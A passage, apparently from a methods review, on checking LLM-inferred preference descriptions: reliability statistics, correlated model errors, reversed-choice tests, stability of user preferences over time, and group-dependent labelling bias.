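where the mean squares MS measure the observed variation for the interaction and for the residual. By chance MS_pm can be the smaller of the two, which gives an impossible negative variance, and the usual practice is to set it to zero. Estimates from a few models are very imprecise. With three models, Kishore's variance between models was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

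The person variance, σ²_p, depends on who is in the study. If nearly everyone likes clear replies equally, σ²_p and G are both close to zero, however consistent the ratings are. This is similar to the low alphas of rare preferences. Because G depends on how much people differ in a given preference, the G for one preference is little guide to the G for another.

Finally, σ²_p can contain errors that all the ratings share. Every model and order in the example uses the same ten comparisons per person, so chance differences in which choices the study recorded count as real differences between people. If they account for 0.15 of the 0.50 in σ²_p, G falls from 0.79 to 0.55 when generalising to the person's other choices. Rating separate subsamples for each person and adding a person × subsample term to the formula corrects for this. A bias common to all the models also inflates σ²_p, and subsamples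 don't remove it.

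## Agreement and accuracy

A bias that every model shares raises both alpha and G, so descriptions can agree closely and still be false. Descriptions with low agreement can still be useful, since two differently worded descriptions can predict the same choices. To find out whether a description is true, an analyst has to compare it with something other than more runs, such as later choices, the person's own explanations or the labels of trained human coders.

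### Mistakes that models share

Suppose two models each apply "prefers short replies" correctly to 80% of comparisons. How much their agreement is worth depends on whether they make their mistakes on the same comparisons:

| Errors | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Agreement | Agreed labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 16% | 12% | 84% | 86% |
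| Identical | 80% | 0% | 20% | 100% | 80% |

When models share more errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate. An analyst who chose a pair of models by agreement alone would pick the pair in the last row.

Several studies suggest that models share errors, though none of the following four concerns preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for accurate models, and for models with the same developer or base architecture. This is a problem for analysts, who usually want the most accurate models. However, accurate models may converge on some wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth than others. The measure doesn't work for yes-or-no codes, where two wrong answers are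 always the same. For those, the analyst needs to know how often both models are wrong about the same comparison.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so the errors of two models have the outcome in common. If half of the events happened and two forecasters guessed independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at 0.86 (0.25/0.29). Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be more informative.

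Models can share a bias even if they disagree about individual cases. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four families of models about 300 writing systems. The models differed in which scripts they knew well, but they misjudged the same features in almost the same directions. When inferring preferences, two models might disagree about which users like short replies but both overestimate how many do.

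Some of the errors that models appear to share come from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a bias toward certain answer letters, and that pattern depended on a single small model. When answers were drawn independently from one model, its errors on different questions showed no detectable correlation. A correlation appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples. A misleading example in a codebook could likewise cause errors throughout a run, which is a reason to vary the examples between runs.

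The closest evidence about people comes from the RealCompanion study, in which AI agents from three companies agreed with each other far more than with each person's reference form.

### Statements that fit almost anyone

Runs can also agree because they produce generic statements such as "prefers clear replies". A good way to detect this is to test how well one person's description predicts another person's choices. Findeis and colleagues did this for the two Chatbot Arena users and for two groups of participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. GPT-4o made the predictions, and the figures are averages over six runs.

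| Whose choices | Number of choices | Own description | The other's description | No description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 93.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 94.4% | 79.6% | 88.9% |
| Group A | 30 | 77.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 80 | 61.5% | 37.9% | 57.1% |

Each description worked best for the people it came from, so it contained something specific to them. But GPT-4o already predicted ten of User A's 12 choices and eight of User B's nine without any description, and the personal descriptions added only about one correct prediction for User A and half of one for User B. Reporting only the 93% and 94% would make the descriptions look much more useful than they were.

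The model also wrote each description from the same choices it later predicted, which favours the "own description" column. Findeis and colleagues chose these users and groups because their preferences differed, so swapping descriptions would probably matter less for two people chosen at random.

The contrast between the groups is larger, but it may not reflect a difference between people. The researchers kept only the comparisons in which Group A chose a reply by the model Mistral-7b. The descriptions of Group A include a preference for concise replies, which could reflect the group's taste or just Mistral's style.

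### Several descriptions of the same choices

Findeis and colleagues observed that quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, an example of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

When many rules are tested against only a few choices, some rules unrelated to the user's taste will almost inevitably fit well. An unrelated rule has a 5.5% chance of matching at least eight of ten choices (56/1,024), so about 22 of 400 such rules would do so by luck. Two runs that each keep three well-fitting rules could easily return six different ones. With 100 choices, hardly any unrelated rule would match at least 80.

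To interpret a disagreement between runs, the analyst should therefore test both descriptions on new comparisons. If they keep making the same predictions, they differ only in wording for an assistant's purposes. If their predictions diverge, the analyst should show the user the comparisons on which they diverge, because the others can't help show which description is right. For "short" and "without filler", a suitable pair would be like the padded 60-word answer and the 150-word answer without pleasantries described earlier. If one description is right and the user follows it 80% of the time, there is a 94% chance that most of the user's choices in five such comparisons would favour it.

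Two different lists of preferences can also both be accurate. For each of five datasets, Movva and colleagues took the ten strongest preferences found by WIMHF and the ten strongest found by Inverse Constitutional AI. Tested separately, 43 of WIMHF's 50 preferences and 28 of Inverse Constitutional AI's 50 significantly predicted people's choices. When one regression per dataset included both lists, 34 and 21 remained significant. Each list therefore contained information that the other lacked, and low overlap would have been a poor reason to discard either. WIMHF tended to find specific traits, such as a dislike of refusals, while Inverse Constitutional AI produced broader principles.

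Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle that fits the data is a concern because a model trained on the data could learn it. They don't claim that the principle caused anyone's choices.

### Original and reversed preferences

Reconstruction accuracy is only informative if the model couldn't have guessed the choices without the description. To test this, Findeis and colleagues used AlpacaEval, which has 648 comparisons, each judged by four people. In each of six runs, GPT-4o wrote a constitution from 65 comparisons, and a model used it to predict the majority choice in 65 others. They then repeated the test with every choice reversed, so that the response labeled as preferred was the one most people had rejected. These early results come from models released in 2024 or before.

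| Model making the predictions | Original, no constitution | Original, with constitution | Reversed, no constitution | Reversed, with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | 35.9% | 39.5% |

On the original choices, the constitution slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy. GPT-4o's own preferences already matched most people's, so the 68.5% accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the constitution was true. On the reversed choices, the constitution raised GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly 40 percentage points, which is much better evidence that the constitution contained real information. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved with the same constitutions, so low reconstruction accuracy can be caused by the model that applies a description.

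The reversed result doesn't show that every principle is accurate. If GPT-4o had chosen the opposite of what it preferred, it would have scored 72.3%, more than it did with the constitutions. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few unpleasant principles can make a model adopt an "opposite persona" and reverse even the choices that no principle covers. A constitution could then score well with only one or two accurate principles.

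When the researchers skipped testing the principles against the choices and filtering them, and instead picked principles at random from the clusters, accuracy on the reversed choices fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. It fell even though a model had found each of those principles a plausible explanation for some choice.

Findeis and colleagues also gave one constitution written by GPT-4o to two Anthropic models. On the reversed choices, it raised Claude 3 Opus's accuracy from 24.2% to 58.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 36.9% to 59.7%, while GPT-4o reached 70.0% with it. Much of the constitution's meaning evidently carried over to the other models. Some loss was likely because the researchers had picked this constitution for its high score with GPT-4o on the training comparisons.

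Artificial data with known rules provides the cleanest check. One such set had ten comparisons for each of three rules, listed in the paper as cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly predicted 37.8% of the choices without a constitution and 86.7% with one. The best constitution favours blue, yet predictions using it were correct for 29 of the 30 choices. That would be impossible if the data favoured green, because all ten colour predictions would then be wrong. The colours in the paper's stated rule therefore seem to be reversed, and the constitution probably describes the data more accurately than the stated rules do.

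### Whether the same principles come back

The constitutions in the appendix also allow a rough comparison between recurrence and accuracy. For each dataset, the appendix shows the best, middling and worst of six runs. The constitutions below have five principles each. The gain is the average improvement in GPT-4o's accuracy over using no constitution.

| Choices | Principles in all three printed runs | Principles in exactly two | Gain in accuracy |
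|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, original | 0 | 3 | −4 points |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 0 | 1 | +39 points |
| PRISM, Group A | 2 | 2 | +19 points |
| PRISM, Group B | 0 | 1 | +4 points |

Only some of the principles recurred, and recurrence was a poor guide to usefulness. The constitutions for the reversed choices gave by far the largest gain but shared only one principle, "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". Those for the original choices repeated more principles and gave no gain. These counts include only identically worded principles, so they miss paraphrases such as "lacks depth in analysis" and "lacks specific examples or details". The AlpacaEval runs also used different random samples of comparisons, which would lower recurrence even if the method were perfectly stable.

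The recurring principle that favours verbose or redundant replies looks doubtful. It appears in three of the six constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices. But when GPT-4o mini applied "contains redundant information" to all 648 comparisons, it found the principle relevant to only 47, and the principle matched the original choice in 21 of those, which is no better than chance. The principle may recur because one of the two generation prompts asks the model for bad traits, so every run starts with some.

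### WIMHF and people's own explanations

Community Alignment includes explanations that some participants wrote for their choices. WIMHF never used these explanations, so Movva and colleagues used them as an outside check. For 5,000 random comparisons, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features that WIMHF found active in that comparison. The model found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

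The baseline is high because each explanation had four chances to match. If the matches were independent, a single random feature would match about 10% of explanations and a single active one about 21%. Alternatively, if some explanations really mention an active feature and the rest match at the random rate, about 41% of explanations do mention one.

This is stronger evidence for the names of the features than for the preferences. The judge was told to ignore direction, so someone who praised a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The active features also describe how the replies differ, whichever one the person chose, and people tend to mention such differences when they explain a choice. Only the regression provides evidence that they like or dislike a feature.

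Explanations aren't a perfect standard either. Movva and colleagues cite classic psychological research showing that people struggle to describe their own reasoning, so a feature that matches no explanation could still have influenced the choice.

The features leave out much more on some datasets than on others. Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700, against 0.716 for a model trained on the full text of the replies. On HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements about helpful and harmless replies, they scored 0.587 against 0.789. Even if every statement in the list for HH-RLHF is true, the list misses most of what makes the choices in that dataset predictable.

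Three machine-learning researchers from outside the project also rated 47 features and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. These ratings don't establish that the features are accurate, because a false statement can also be clear and interesting.

### Summaries that people like

Experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, with 450 participants on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, give some reason to doubt that people are the best judges of statements about themselves. Each participant made 20 choices. In two of the three conditions, participants also corrected the program's inferences in one of the two ways described earlier. The program then fitted one model to the choices alone and another to the choices and corrections. Participants compared the two resulting summaries without knowing which was which, and the researchers measured how well each model predicted choices left out of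 the fitting.

| Task and type of correction | Change in accuracy from using the corrections | Average preference for the summary that used them |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +0.64 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 points (p = 0.84) | +1.07 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +1.37 |

The last column comes from a six-point scale on which positive values favour the summary with corrections. Participants preferred that summary in every condition, including the one where the corrections did not improve accuracy. Their preference was about twice as strong for films as for dilemmas, although the gains in accuracy were no larger for films.

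One likely explanation is that people recognised their own corrections. Someone who has just affirmed "likes action" will probably favour a summary that puts action near the top. The summary may also have been right about tastes that 20 film choices barely tested. The two columns also don't describe exactly the same models, since only the accuracy figures use the settings that the researchers tuned afterwards.

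In the third condition, without corrections, the named dimensions predicted choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. This is good evidence that the dimensions capture something real, but it doesn't show that their names are right, because a standard statistical method that finds directions without naming them predicted film choices about equally well.

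### How stable people are

Every check against later choices assumes that people still want what they wanted before. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with computer scientists who used an AI system to write research reports. For each question, the system proposed eight actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the user ticked the ones they wanted. Over five weeks, 19 users made 8,103 such decisions.

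Five months later, 18 of them chose again for four of their old questions. Their new selections predicted the old ones with an F1 score of 0.672, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. GPT-5, which was given each user's earlier selections, scored 0.664 on the same questions.

GPT-5 still had room to improve on the most stable users. The scores for individual users ranged from 0.434 to 0.945. GPT-5 did better than the users' own later selections for some of the least stable users, but worse for the most stable.

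People's agreement with themselves isn't a strict ceiling on a model's accuracy. Suppose a user picks the shorter of two replies with 80% probability, independently each time. If the user chooses between the same replies twice, the two choices will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But a model that always predicts the shorter reply will be right 80% of the time, because its predictions don't vary randomly.

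Some of the changes had good reasons. One user first wanted a definition of fall detection because it suited the report's audience, and later rejected it because the user already knew what a fall was. The description "wants definitions" was true on only one of these occasions, but "wants definitions when writing for newcomers" could have been true on both.

DRACULA also compares several kinds of information about a user. All of these predictions came from GPT-5, and each score has a standard error of about 0.02:

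| Information given to the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Selections by all users | 0.614 |
| Five rules the user wrote | 0.603 |
| Five rules a model inferred from the user's selections | 0.631 |
| The user's own past selections | 0.683 |

The inferred rules did slightly better than the rules people wrote about themselves, though the difference could be chance. Neither did as well as the raw selections, so reducing a history to five sentences seems to lose useful information. When the system proposed new actions, users accepted 85.7% of those based on their past selections and 74.1% of those based on their own rules. Stated preferences are therefore a questionable standard for judging an inferred description, at least if the aim is to predict a person's choices.

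### How unreliability limits correlation

Random error in either measure limits how strongly a description can correlate with anything else. Suppose a study scores how much each person likes short replies and correlates the scores with answers to a questionnaire. Each observed score is the sum of a stable part and a random error:

X = T_X + E_X and Y = T_Y + E_Y

The reliability of X, written r_XX, is the share of its variance that comes from T_X. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do increase the variances. It follows that

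corr(X, Y) = corr(T_X, T_Y) × √(r_XX × r_YY)

With a reliability of 0.64 for the inferred scores and 0.81 for the questionnaire, the observed correlation can't exceed √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72, even if the stable parts of the two measures match perfectly. An observed correlation of 0.54 would then suggest a correlation of 0.54/0.72 = 0.75 between the stable parts. Comparing 0.54 with 1 instead of 0.72 would understate how well the inferred scores agree with the questionnaire.

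The reliability has to include every source of random error that matters for the comparison. In the earlier example with several models and sample orders, two runs of one model correlated at 0.80, but a single rating had a G of 0.50. Using 0.80 as the reliability gives an upper limit of 0.80 on the correlation with this questionnaire, while using 0.50 gives 0.64. An analyst who used the higher reliability would blame the description for errors that came from the choice of model and sample order.

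The formula also fails if the two measures share errors. If people answer the questionnaire just after making their choices, a bad mood could affect both, and the correlation could exceed the limit.

### Errors that depend on who is being described

Random errors weaken a real relationship, but systematic ones can create a false relationship or reverse a real one. The best evidence comes from *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023), which studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. The paper compared their labels with those of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 on 19 codes, such as religious aspirations.

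All three models assigned most codes too often, so agreement between them wouldn't have exposed the error. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

For many codes, the models' errors also depended on who was speaking, such as whether they were a refugee, and this changed the conclusions. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's labels, the difference was reversed and not statistically significant. ChatGPT's labels also linked low ambitions to having a son as the eldest child, which the sociologists' labels didn't support.

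Small models trained on the sociologists' labels did better, with an average F1 of 0.54 compared with 0.41 for ChatGPT. Their errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes, about what chance would produce at the 5% level. The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because they were trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same sociologists who set the standard, while the language models were given four examples per code. The language models are also very old, and they were given machine translations. The journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), reaches the same conclusion about bias. Newer models may make fewer errors, but measuring accuracy alone won't show whether the remaining errors are related to speakers' characteristics.

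The same thing could easily happen with preferences. Suppose 40% of younger users and 40% of older users like short replies. A model correctly identifies all of them, but it also assigns "prefers short replies" to 30% of the younger users who don't like them and 10% of the older users who don't. It will report the preference for 58% of the younger group and 46% of the older one. Every run could give this same result, with an alpha of 1, and a larger sample would make the false difference look more certain.

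### Choosing a check

No single check covers every use of a preference statement, because each use relies on a different claim:

| Use | Claim that has to be true | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that writes for one person | The description predicts what this person will want next. | Accuracy on later choices, compared with no description and with other people's descriptions |
| An audit of feedback data | The data reward this trait. | A test on comparisons that played no part in finding the trait |
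| A profile that users can edit | Users recognise themselves, and their corrections help. | Users' ratings and predictive accuracy, reported separately |
| A comparison between groups | The errors don't depend on the group. | Human labels for a sample from each group, with a test for differences in the errors |
| An explanation of why people choose | The trait itself causes the choice. | New choices between replies that differ only in that trait |

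The most useful later choices for testing an assistant's description of a user's preferences are those on which competing descriptions disagree. The test should also cover more than one occasion, as DRACULA's users show.

An auditor can also change the data. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons that most strongly showed a dislike of refusals, then trained a model on the result. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and other scores hardly changed. This confirms that training on the original votes made the model less safe. It doesn't show what the voters were thinking, but an auditor can repair the data without knowing that.

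A result from one row of the table may not support a claim in another row. In Community Alignment, people generally preferred lists to paragraphs, and an auditor could safely report that. But Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of participants preferred paragraphs, so an assistant that copied the auditor's statement into everyone's profile would be wrong about that 18%.
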